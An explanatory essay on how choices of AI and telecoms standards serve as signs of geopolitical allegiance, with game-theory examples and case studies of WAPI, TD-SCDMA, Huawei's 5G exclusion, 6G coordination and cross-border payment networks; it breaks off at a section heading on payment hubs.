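# AI safety standards as signs of geopolitical allegiance

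## How a technical standard can show which side a country is on

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification for how to make, run or test something. Standards for artificial intelligence cover matters such as how a company manages the risks of its AI systems, how a laboratory measures what a model can do, and which accidents a developer has to report. Governments choose among these standards partly on merit, but they also know that other governments will treat the choice as evidence of which bloc they belong to. A bloc is a group of states that give each other preferential access to technology, markets or security and limit that access for outsiders.

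In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a non-binding, US-led grouping on AI supply chains, and in July it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai. US officials then drafted a letter warning 35 partner governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing group. "You can't have it both ways", one official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). The letter had still not been sent in early November, according to the Astana Times commentary *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). Joining a group differs from adopting a standard, but the officials treated membership the way people treat standards, as a technical choice that shows whose partner a country is.

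That inference is sometimes sound and often isn't. Telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of how standards work, and a little game theory.

### How a voluntary document becomes hard to refuse

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is compulsory. Many kinds of organisation write standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private federations of national standards bodies, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Europe has regional standards bodies, engineers write standards through their professional association, the IEEE, and some government agencies publish their own frameworks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*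 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from just four organisations.

Most of these documents are not binding when they are published. They gain force later, most directly when a legislature cites a standard in a law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The European Union uses a softer version. The European Commission asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to match the EU's AI Act, and regulators in all 27 member states will presume that a system meeting those standards also meets the corresponding parts of the Act. A company may comply some other way, but then it has to prove from scratch that it complies, which few companies want to do.

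China goes further by making some of its AI standards compulsory. It issues compulsory national standards under the prefix GB, including its 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content, and recommended ones under GB/T, which gain force when a regulator relies on them. Faveri and colleagues describe China's domestic AI standards as mandatory, which is a little too broad.

If a government buys only from suppliers who meet a standard, that standard is as binding as law for anyone who wants the contract. Large private customers can have the same effect. Under the WTO agreement, members must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A specification chosen by an international committee can therefore become law in countries that had little to do with writing it.

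Conformity assessment is the next step, in which a test laboratory, auditor or certifier checks that something meets a standard. The weakest form is a supplier's own declaration. The stronger form is a certificate from an independent body whose competence is checked by an accreditation agency. A 2021 New York City law on hiring software requires a version of this for AI. It bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year.

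Checking the same product again in every country is expensive, so governments sometimes sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's test results or certificates. The United States and the European Community signed one in 1998 that covered telecoms equipment among other goods. Under such an agreement, both sides keep their own rules, but an American laboratory can test a product against European rules and European authorities will accept the result. Each government gives up the right to insist on its own examiners. Mutual recognition therefore carries political weight that a shared specification may lack, since two rivals can use the same test procedure for years without trusting each other's results.

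### Four things an AI standard can specify

A management-system standard covers the organisation rather than the model. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Auditors certifying a company against it check for things like a written AI policy, people with assigned responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks and a record of fixing what went wrong. A company that followed its procedures could pass and still release a dangerous model. Faveri and colleagues think this standard is about as close to general adoption as any could be so early in a technology's life. It probably helps that the standard requires little that a well-run company anywhere would refuse to do.

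An evaluation standard specifies how to test what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain computer system each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a 5% success rate, while a laboratory that tests the same model but allows 50 attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Both laboratories are reporting honestly. Comparing two governments' results therefore means very little unless a standard fixes the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities, and the scoring.

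Thresholds for dangerous capabilities set the level at which a developer must add safeguards, tell a government or stop. One example is the point at which a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU's AI Act uses a cruder proxy and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It is harder for governments to agree on thresholds than on test methods, because two governments can accept the same test score and still disagree about how much danger is too much.

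Incident reporting needs a shared definition of an incident, a deadline, a recipient and a list of what the report must contain. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such rules are ordinary regulation within one jurisdiction, but reporting across borders tells a foreign government where a country's AI systems failed, so a state has good reason to withhold reports from a government it regards as an adversary.

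### Why states fight over standards they all want

Some standards cause almost no disputes. Faveri and colleagues use the shipping container as their example of useful agreement. Countries can drive on different sides of the road and have different speed limits and rest rules for drivers, as long as none of them requires a container that foreign ships and cranes can't handle. Once countries have agreed on a size, hardly anyone gains by trying to change it.

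Other standards make some countries richer than others. Firms whose designs go into the specification collect patent royalties and have products ready to sell, while everyone else pays to retool. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that such unequal gains are normal in broadcasting, satellite imaging, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. Scholars of international institutions had mostly studied market failure, in which states can't secure a gain they would all like, and better information and institutions solve the problem. Krasner argued that in communications, states readily see that they need to coordinate but disagree about which arrangement to adopt.

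Suppose countries A and B can each use standard X, which A's firms designed, or standard Y, which B's firms designed. If both use X, A gets a payoff of 30 and B gets 20. If both use Y, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, their systems don't connect and both get 0. Both countries do better under either agreement than under none, but neither can improve on one agreement without making the other worse off. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier, and more information will not settle which point on it two countries should pick. In the disputes Krasner studied, relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. A country can use power to determine who takes part in the negotiations, to move first so that the other side must respond to a choice already made, or to change the other side's payoffs by adding rewards and threats from another field.

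AI fits this picture imperfectly. A phone that uses the wrong radio standard is useless, but AI models still run when two countries test them by different methods. If the payoff from going separate ways is 22 each instead of 0, the two countries together get 44 when they split and 50 when they agree, so splitting is still wasteful. But B would get only 20 from accepting X, so it holds out, as A would if the proposal were Y. Companies pay for duplicate audits, and small companies suffer most, but these costs aren't large enough to force a deal. If A then threatens to withhold something worth 5 to B, such as a supply of advanced chips, holding out is worth only 17 to B. B therefore accepts X, though its engineers may think no better of it than before.

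Power only partly explains whose standards prevail, though, because private organisations write many of them and governments can't simply tell those organisations what to do. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, argues that influence in these organisations depends on how well a country's domestic institutions fit the international ones. Each country has one member body in ISO and in IEC, and the chance to shape a standard comes while a committee is still drafting it. Countries with a single, well-ordered national system hear about proposals in time and arrive with one agreed position. Most European countries have such systems for product standards. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its firms often learned of proposals late or took conflicting positions. Büthe and Mattli's surveys of firms supported the theory, as did evidence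 from accounting, where the United States had both the more unified domestic system and the advantage.

The evidence is mainly about Americans and Europeans before the current AI boom, so it has little direct bearing on China. It is still a useful warning that a standard may reflect one country's influence because that country's delegates came prepared, and that the states that later adopt it may have no political reason for doing so.

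### When a choice is informative

The economics of signalling, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), offers a way to tell which choices are informative. Employers can't see directly which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, there is a level of education that only the able will find worth the effort. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful. They couldn't do this if everyone found the degree equally hard to get, however hard that was.

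James Fearon applied the idea to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state that wants others to believe in its commitments can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by making it harmful to go back on its word later, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters will remember. Technical choices can do either. Ripping out working equipment sinks costs, while signing a public declaration ties a government's hands if somebody will punish it for breaking the promise.

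In a hypothetical case, a bloc leader, the patron, gives any country that adopts its standard a benefit worth 5, such as cash, cheap loans or access to chips. Each adopter spends 2 on engineering. A country aligned with the patron loses nothing else, so it gains 3 overall and adopts. An unaligned country would also lose 5 in dealings with the rival bloc, leaving it 2 worse off, so it declines. An observer who initially thought the two types equally likely can be certain of a country's type once it has chosen.

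Small changes wreck this result.

| Situation | Aligned country's net gain | Unaligned country's net gain | Who adopts | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron pays 5; costs are 2 and 7 | +3 | −2 | Aligned only | Which type each country is |
| Patron pays 5; adoption costs everyone 1 | +4 | +4 | Both | Nothing |
| Patron pays 8; costs are 2 and 7 | +6 | +1 | Both | Nothing |
| Patron pays 1; costs are 2 and 7 | −1 | −6 | Neither | Nothing |
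| Patron pays 5; the standard also saves every adopter 3 | +6 | +1 | Both | Nothing |
| Patron pays 5; countries can use both standards, so each pays only 2 | +3 | +3 | Both | Nothing |

The choice is informative only while the total benefit of adopting lies between the two costs, here 2 and 7. A leader therefore can't fully succeed at both attracting as many adopters as possible and learning who its friends are, because benefits generous enough to attract everyone make adoption uninformative.

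Real cases are rarely this clear, because unaligned countries differ from one another. Suppose there are ten aligned and ten unaligned countries, and four of the unaligned ones do so little business with the rival bloc that they would lose only 4 in total by adopting. The benefit is 5, so they adopt. Ten of the fourteen adopters are then aligned, so learning that a country has adopted raises the probability that it is aligned from 50% to about 71%. That is useful evidence, but too weak to base an alliance on. Refusal is stronger evidence in this example, since all six countries that refuse are unaligned.

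### Four tests for a marker of allegiance

A country's choice of standard or membership is a marker of allegiance when others infer from it which bloc the country belongs to.

A country's choice of standard can show its allegiance only if others can see the choice. Signing ceremonies, published procurement rules and bans are easy to see. When a ministry quietly copies a foreign test procedure into its own manual, the choice may strongly reflect its sympathies, but outsiders don't see it. Much of the work of technical committees doesn't signal allegiance either, because hardly anyone outside them follows it.

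The standard also has to be hard to combine with the rival choice. In the example, the unaligned country's extra loss of 5 came entirely from what it lost with the other bloc, and when that loss vanished both types adopted the standard. Most management-system standards are easy to combine with others. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also follow the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with some extra paperwork. Choices can be exclusive because two systems won't work together, or because a government forbids combining them, as the draft American letter would. Kazakhstan had little to lose by joining both groups. A rule against double membership would give countries more to lose by doing so, and membership would then be a stronger sign of allegiance.

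If adopting a standard is a sign of allegiance, a bloc leader should be rewarding or punishing the choice. Without the leader's reward, even the aligned country in the example would lose 2 by adopting, so it stays out. A penalty of 5 for refusing works as well as a reward of 5 for adopting, since either way a country adopts if its costs are below 5. The evidence to look for is a change in something the country values, such as an export licence, a loan, market access, a seat in a group or intelligence sharing. Speeches are weaker evidence, and an unsent draft is weaker still, though it shows that some officials already see the choice as a sign of allegiance.

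Last, a country's choice of standard shows allegiance only if technical merit, market size and price don't explain it. Observers skip this test most often, and it is the hardest to apply. If a standard is better or cheaper for everyone, unaligned countries will adopt it too. A country that sells half its exports to the European Union has a strong reason to follow European rules even if it isn't politically aligned with the EU. The best evidence comes from checking whether countries with similar trade and budgets but different alliances chose differently, or from finding a country that changed its standard when its alliances changed but the available products did not.

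Security concerns make this last test harder to apply. A government that refuses a rival's equipment because it fears spying is making a technical judgement that may be correct but also depends on who its rivals are, so merit and allegiance can't be fully separated. It helps to ask whether the government scrutinised equipment from friendly countries as closely, and whether any test result would have reassured it. If the answer to both is no, the standard of proof was political.

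The tests also don't show what a country intended. Observers infer alignment from what they believe a choice cost, and they can be wrong. If Washington thinks that adopting a Chinese standard costs an unaligned country 7, it will treat every adopter as China's partner, including one that adopted the standard for a discount at a real cost of 1. Kazakhstan had similarly practical reasons for joining both groups. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that both of the country's national supercomputers run on American-designed Nvidia chips, and that the first was late because Kazakhstan was waiting for a US export licence. China is a neighbour and one of its main trading partners, and offers technology to countries that have little of their own, according to Haidar's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival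 U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026). Joining both also fits a foreign policy that has long avoided exclusive alignment, as The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) observes. An American official still doubted that such a country could be a credible partner.

Misreading a country's choice of standard can also push that country toward the other side. If a patron wrongly concludes that the country has sided with its rival and stops supplying it, the country has less to lose by moving closer to the rival. A few years later it may well be aligned with the rival, and the officials who misread its first choice will have what looks like good evidence that they were right.

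## Mobile phone and wireless standards

Governments fought over wireless and mobile phone standards long before they fought over AI standards, and the results are now fairly clear. China has been at the centre of the biggest disputes since 2000. It tried to make its own Wi-Fi encryption compulsory and built its own third-generation (3G) phone system. Later it defended Huawei, its largest maker of telecoms equipment, when the United States urged other countries to keep the company out of their fifth-generation (5G) networks. Only the Huawei dispute became a serious test of allegiance, although it was also the only one in which both sides used the same technical standard.

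### WAPI and the vote at ISO

Anyone nearby can pick up data sent over Wi-Fi, and the encryption in early Wi-Fi was easy to break. The engineers' association IEEE wrote a replacement called 802.11i. China wrote a different one, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), and announced in 2003 that wireless devices sold in the country would have to include it.

China kept WAPI's encryption algorithm secret and shared it only with selected Chinese companies. To sell in China, a foreign manufacturer therefore had to partner with one of 11 domestic firms, some of them its competitors (Ellinger, 2006, slides for a Stanford course). China's motives were mostly commercial. According to *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006), China wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its own companies an edge.

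The US government treated the mandate as a trade barrier. In March 2004 the secretary of state, the commerce secretary and the trade representative wrote jointly to Beijing to object, and Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China rather than comply. China suspended the mandate in April.

China then took WAPI to ISO, which put WAPI and 802.11i through fast-track ballots that closed in March 2006. National bodies voted on each proposal separately, so they could have approved both. To pass, a fast-track proposal needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members and no more than a quarter of all votes against it. InformationWeek reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* put WAPI's support at 8 of 25 members, while the Chinese academic network CERNET carried a statement from WAPI's backers giving 8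 votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. Eight of 25 is 32%, so these figures can't all have the same denominator, but WAPI lost badly in every report.

National bodies had enough reason to vote for 802.11i over WAPI even if they had no interest in pleasing the United States. Some said in their comments that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process, and 802.11i was already well established in the market. A few may also have wanted to please Washington. China's standards group accused the IEEE of conspiring against WAPI, insulting China and using threats, as Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006) recounted, and asked ISO to annul the result. China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) still argued for WAPI as a stand-alone international standard.

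WAPI survived inside China. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it. A phone can support both kinds of encryption at little extra cost, so nobody took Apple's decision as a sign of allegiance.

### TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G

In the late 1990s China also began work on a 3G phone system, TD-SCDMA, with help from the German company Siemens. Its two main rivals were WCDMA, which European and Japanese firms led, and CDMA2000, which came largely from the American company Qualcomm. The International Telecommunication Union approved all three. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers, and the two foreign systems to China Mobile's smaller state-owned competitors.

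One reason for backing a domestic system was patent royalties. IT World Canada described both the Chinese government and Chinese industry as resenting endless payments to foreign patent holders. Another reason concerned China's own operators. Paul Denlinger, a consultant interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, thought the government had decided that China Mobile was too big, so it gave the strongest operator the least mature technology to weaken it. The state probably didn't see 3G purely as a question of national loyalty, since it gave the foreign systems to two other companies it owned.

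Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) cited a Nomura Securities estimate that China Mobile's TD-SCDMA network would cost more than 188 billion yuan by the end of 2014. The article put the total, including promotions and phone subsidies, at about 200 billion yuan, or roughly $32 billion. Few good handsets supported the system, and China Mobile could not sell an iPhone until January 2014, when its customers were about to move to 4G. Hardly any foreign operator adopted TD-SCDMA, so other countries never had occasion to take sides over it.

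Opinions differ on whether TD-SCDMA failed. Yan and Li's *Balancing Between ‘De Facto’ and ‘De Jure’ in Standard-setting Strategy* treats it as a success and WAPI as a failure, while a Stanford researcher in another Knowledge at Wharton article called the 3G policy a mistake that China would never admit. Both views are reasonable. TD-SCDMA was a poor investment as a phone network, but it taught Chinese engineers how to get a specification through an international body, a skill they later used differently.

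The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for most of the world's mobile networks. It unites seven regional telecoms standards organisations, two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, India and South Korea. Companies send most of the delegates, who usually decide by consensus. 3GPP's specifications have no legal standing until the regional organisations republish them as standards (IEEE ComSoc, *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*, 2026), so a Chinese standard and an American one can contain the same text.

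For 4G, 3GPP wrote a single standard, LTE, with two modes. One uses separate frequencies for sending and receiving, and the other alternates between them on a single frequency, as TD-SCDMA had done. China backed the second mode. Sprint in the United States, SoftBank in Japan and Bharti Airtel in India then used it too, because they held spectrum that suited it. China gained much more influence this way than it had with TD-SCDMA, its own system, and the operators that adopted its preferred mode were not signalling political allegiance.

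Marukawa (2014) reviewed this history and concluded that winning a standards war had become less profitable. He also concluded that how hard countries fight depends on the expected market size and the cost of switching between standards. Once cheap chips could handle several systems at once, excluding a rival's system brought less profit.

The Chinese public once treated a vote in 3GPP as a question of loyalty. In 2016 delegates had to choose the error-correcting codes for 5G, which let a receiver repair a damaged signal. Huawei championed polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred LDPC codes. 3GPP adopted both, using LDPC for the data and polar codes for the control signals. In 2018 Chinese internet users learned that Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had supported LDPC in an early round, and accused it of betraying its country. Lenovo's founder had to defend the company in public.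 The case suggests that a little-known committee vote can become a sign of allegiance years later if enough people hear about it.

### How buying from Huawei became a loyalty test

By 2018 Huawei was selling 5G equipment that many operators considered good and cheap. Krolikowski and Hall describe the resulting dilemma for middle powers without equipment makers of their own. Operators in these countries wanted Huawei's equipment, while the US government and several intelligence agencies warned against it.

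The American case against Huawei rested largely on who could give the company orders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law appears to require Chinese companies to do intelligence work for the state. A supplier also sends software updates throughout a network's life, so equipment that is secure when installed could be compromised later. Britain had run a centre to inspect Huawei's code since 2010. Its overseers found many engineering flaws and did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, but inspections could not rule out what Beijing might order later.

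Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague in May 2019 and produced the Prague Proposals, a non-binding statement that named neither China nor Huawei. It advised governments to consider whether a foreign state could influence a supplier, how that state was governed, and whether it had security agreements with the buyer's country. This moved attention from the equipment to the supplier's government. The EU's 5G security toolbox of January 2020 similarly recommended that member states assess each supplier's risk profile and restrict high-risk suppliers, excluding them from the most sensitive parts of a network where necessary. Each member state decided which suppliers were high-risk.

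US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei equipment could lose intelligence sharing, military ties and partnerships with Washington. In August 2020 the State Department launched the full version of its Clean Network programme, which asked governments and operators to exclude Chinese suppliers entirely. By January 2021 American officials claimed that about 60 countries and 200 telecoms companies had joined.

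The US campaign against Huawei turned buying telecoms equipment into a test of allegiance. A national ban is easy to see, and a government can't ban Huawei while welcoming it, although an operator can mix suppliers. The United States had threatened governments that allowed Huawei and sometimes rewarded those that excluded it. In January 2021 its development finance agency offered Ecuador billions of dollars to refinance debt owed to China, on terms that kept Chinese firms out of Ecuador's telecoms networks.

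China made it costly for countries to exclude Huawei. Sweden, the home of Huawei's competitor Ericsson, barred Huawei in October 2020. In China's large round of 5G orders the next year, Ericsson's share fell to about 2%, from about 11% the year before. The Strategist's *Cybersecurity and geopolitics* (2019) had already described worries in Southeast Asia about a division into "Team America" and "Team China".

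The American count of Clean Network members is much weaker evidence of allegiance than the bans. The network had no treaty, and the State Department kept the membership list itself. In November 2020 Brazil gave Washington the statement it wanted by declaring support for the programme's principles, but this barely constrained Brazilian policy. A year later Brazil auctioned 5G licences under rules that left commercial operators free to buy from Huawei.

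In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of its 5G access networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. This pressure created a genuine technical reason for Britain to change its policy, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the products. In July the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

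### Which countries excluded Huawei

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) is the most useful test of this. It uses news reports to score the positions of 70 large and medium-sized economies on Huawei as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen countries were using Huawei without apparent restrictions, and 23 were open to it. Another 23 had imposed considerable restrictions or had operators that were choosing other suppliers. Only six had a full ban: Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

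The researchers then used ordered logit, a regression for outcomes that can be ranked but have no measurable distance between ranks. They tested three explanations: fear of Chinese power, reliance on American protection, and trade. Reliance on American protection was the best explanation of the three. The table gives the model's predicted probabilities when one characteristic changes and the others stay at their averages.

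| Characteristic | Unrestricted use of Huawei | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No US alliance or partnership | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US alliance or partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops in the country | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops in the country | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms imports from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Trade mattered much less. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were more accepting of Huawei, but exports to China, total trade with China, all three measures of trade with the United States and distance from Beijing made no significant difference. A master's thesis by Li also found that arms transfers from great powers were pivotal to policy on Chinese 5G technology, though it found a larger role for economic dependence.

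These results have some problems. Christie and colleagues ran a separate model for each explanation, so they didn't control for trade or the size of the economy when testing the role of troops. Countries that host many American troops are often rich, and rich countries can more easily afford to buy from Ericsson or its Finnish competitor Nokia. The scoring is also partly circular. A country could count as restrictive because it had signed a 5G security agreement with the United States, which is how Bulgaria got its score, and allies are more likely to sign those. A country could also count as restrictive because its operators had bought from Nokia or Ericsson, perhaps for purely commercial reasons.

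Christie and colleagues also didn't test price or how much Huawei equipment a country already had, so they can't show that alliances mattered more than either. Existing equipment must have mattered somewhat, because most early 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, and an operator with Huawei's 4G equipment often had to replace it to use another company's 5G. Germany, a close American ally that hosts tens of thousands of American troops, had a lot of Huawei equipment and didn't agree on removal until 2024. Even then, the agreement covered only the network core, by the end of 2026, and the software that manages the antennas, by the end of 2029. But Britain also had a lot of Huawei equipment, and it ordered a full removal in 2020.

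The chief executives of 17 European operators have attacked a proposed EU law that would require operators to remove high-risk equipment, saying it could use up money they need for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Alliances with the United States don't explain several countries' policies on Huawei. The Philippines is a US treaty ally, yet Christie and colleagues put it in the group with unrestricted use. South Korea hosts one of the largest American garrisons in the world and was still open to Huawei. India and Vietnam have no alliance with the United States, but both appear among the more restrictive countries. India had fought a deadly border clash with China in 2020, and Vietnam was developing its own equipment. Security ties to Washington are the best predictor tested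 on this scale, but an observer who sees one country reject Huawei still has a good chance of misreading its reasons.

### One standard for both sides

Countries that banned Huawei built their 5G networks to the same 3GPP specifications as countries that bought all their equipment from it, and phones from either group worked in the other. Huawei's engineers attended the same standards meetings as Ericsson's and Qualcomm's, and the polar codes Huawei had promoted went into every 5G phone. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge phone makers up to $2.50 per 5G handset for its patents, so it can earn money from phones sold in Australia even though Australia bars its equipment from 5G networks. Governments showed their allegiance through their choice of supplier, not by adopting the standard.

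Keeping a single global standard was in almost everyone's interest. With a separate Western standard, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm would have lost the benefits of a world market, and a separate Chinese standard would have repeated China Mobile's experience with 3G.

The United States nearly disrupted the arrangement by accident. In May 2019 the Commerce Department tried to weaken Huawei by putting it on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to share American technology covered by export rules with it. Those rules don't apply to published information, and 3GPP publishes the proposals its members submit. But engineers also settle a lot in side conversations, emails and unpublished drafts, and company lawyers couldn't be sure that explaining a design to someone from Huawei was legal. For a few days the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals.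 Some American companies held back in standards meetings while Huawei's delegates carried on as before, which gave Huawei more room to shape the standard.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule to let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence, provided they did so to develop a standard in a recognised voluntary body. Only a month earlier, the department had moved to cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Washington was letting companies write standards with Huawei while telling its allies not to buy from it. This made sense if the aim was to limit Huawei's sales without giving up American influence over the technology.

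The exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Three other Chinese companies on the Entity List belonged to the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for mixing equipment from different suppliers. In 2021 Nokia, though Finnish, suspended its technical work in the alliance because it feared American penalties. In September 2022 the Commerce Department extended the exemption to every organisation on the list and widened it to include software and some encryption technology. The common standard therefore depends partly on an American regulation that a later administration could withdraw.

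The United States has been stricter about who tests phones than about who drafts the standards for them. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising test laboratories owned or controlled by companies it regards as security threats. American regulators therefore trust fewer Chinese laboratories to test phones, although American and Chinese engineers can still agree on common standards.

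### Is the single standard holding for 6G?

In June 2026, more than 590 delegates to 3GPP met in Singapore and approved a timetable for Release 21, the specifications that will contain the first version of 6G. The final files are due in March 2029. *6G's Foundations Take Shape in Dalian* (Ofinno, 2026) reports that working groups had met in Dalian, China, shortly before the Singapore meeting and agreed technical baselines for the radio and the core network. 3GPP has already decided to keep 5G's use of LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control signals, as Lipford (2026) reported for the US public safety network in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*.

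The most stubborn technical argument at the moment is a commercial one between operators and equipment makers over how to move from 5G to 6G, and it doesn't divide China from the West. Operators want one cheap path that they can follow mostly by updating software. In June the radio group's chairman, from Samsung, said that no decisions on migration were possible. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026) reports that on 1 December the operators' alliance NGMN still needed more information from equipment makers, with the next 3GPP plenary due to open in Boston on 7 December.

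Spectrum could cause more friction. The United States opened the whole 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020, while China set aside the upper part of the band for mobile networks in 2023. A presidential memorandum of December 2025 directed American agencies to plan for clearing 7.125 to 7.4 GHz for 6G (Bennet, 2026, *NTIA Rallies 20+ Allied Nations Around New 6G Security Initiative*). The research firm Téral sees a risk of fragmentation in disputes over spectrum and network architecture, although it expects 6G to be evolutionary (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*). Supporting different frequencies makes phones more expensive but doesn't require different standards, and 4G and 5G already work across dozens of bands.

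Governments are organising earlier for 6G than they did for 5G. The United States and nine allies endorsed shared design principles in the *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G* (2024), published by the US telecoms agency NTIA. The number of governments rose to 25 in July 2026 with NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026). The signatories refer to leadership by "like-minded nations" and the dangers of "high-risk" infrastructure, without naming China. They plan to explore coordinating their work with industry in standards bodies.

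The list looks a lot like the earlier map of Huawei restrictions. Christie and colleagues scored 70 countries, 16 of which signed. In 2021, 14 of those 16 were restricting or avoiding Huawei, compared with 15 of the 54 that didn't sign. The other two of the 16, the Philippines and South Korea, had been more welcoming to Huawei but are US treaty allies. India and Vietnam, which had restricted Huawei for their own reasons, didn't sign.

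By signing, these governments have said which group they belong to, but they haven't yet given anything up. They agreed to name contact points, exchange findings and meet in 2027. Under the text, they can still take their own positions in standards bodies and don't have to exclude any supplier. ATIS, the American partner in 3GPP, welcomed the initiative and understood it as a commitment to keep relying on industry-led global standards bodies.

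Guancha, a Chinese news site, calls the US-led 6G group a "small circle" formed to contain China in *美国拉24国搞6G“小圈子”抱团围堵，中国手握这张牌* (2026), and puts China's share of the world's 6G patent applications at about 40%. Yan (2026), in *Competition in the age of 6G*, makes a similar complaint about American efforts to limit China's participation. In June, Tomás (2026) reported in *China launches 6G pilot program as field trials accelerate* that China had launched a 6G pilot programme to support a later commercial launch. With so large a share of patent applications, Chinese firms stand to earn far more from a common 6G standard than from a national one.

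American officials have mostly argued for coordination on equipment, too. Deputy Commerce Secretary Paul Dabbar made that case in a speech in October. *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment* (Keith, 2026), which covers the speech, presents shared standards as a way for allied suppliers to gain scale abroad. The pressure on 3GPP would increase greatly if the allies demanded security features deliberately designed so that Chinese companies could not supply them. The next big negotiation is over frequencies, at the ITU's World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027.

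## Payment networks

Rival countries share payment standards much as they share the 5G standard. But international payments run through a few central organisations, and a government with authority over one of them can cut off other countries' banks. The United States and the European Union have done this to Iran and Russia, while Russia and China have built their own payment systems. Joining one of these systems is sometimes a sign of allegiance, but more often a country joins because its traders need the currency.

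### How money crosses a border

Suppose a furniture importer in Kenya owes a Vietnamese factory $50,000. The importer's bank in Nairobi and the factory's bank in Hanoi have no accounts with each other, but each keeps dollars at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent.

The Nairobi bank deducts the money from the importer's account. It then instructs its correspondent to pay the Hanoi bank, using a message sent over SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. The correspondent checks the names against sanctions lists, deducts $50,000 from the Nairobi bank's account and pays the Hanoi bank's correspondent through an American settlement system. That correspondent adds the money to the Hanoi bank's account and notifies the bank, which credits the factory. Many payments take a longer route, often through three to five intermediary banks, according to Xinhua's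 *26 financial institutions sign on as direct participants with e-CNY Center International* (2026).

SWIFT carries payment messages between banks but doesn't move money. The dollars move only between accounts in New York, so American sanctions law applies even to a dollar payment from Kenya to Vietnam.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Fixes what a payment instruction contains and how to lay it out | ISO 20022, SWIFT's older MT messages |
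| Messaging network | Carries instructions securely between banks | SWIFT, Russia's SPFS |
| Settlement system | Moves money between banks' accounts | Fedwire and CHIPS for dollars, CIPS for yuan |
| Card scheme | Sets the rules for accepting cards, routes requests for approval and works out what banks owe each other | Visa, Mastercard, China's UnionPay, Russia's Mir |

A bank cannot move dollars without its New York correspondent, even if it can still send messages. If it loses SWIFT instead, it can still own dollars and send instructions by a slower method.

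### How a hub becomes a weapon

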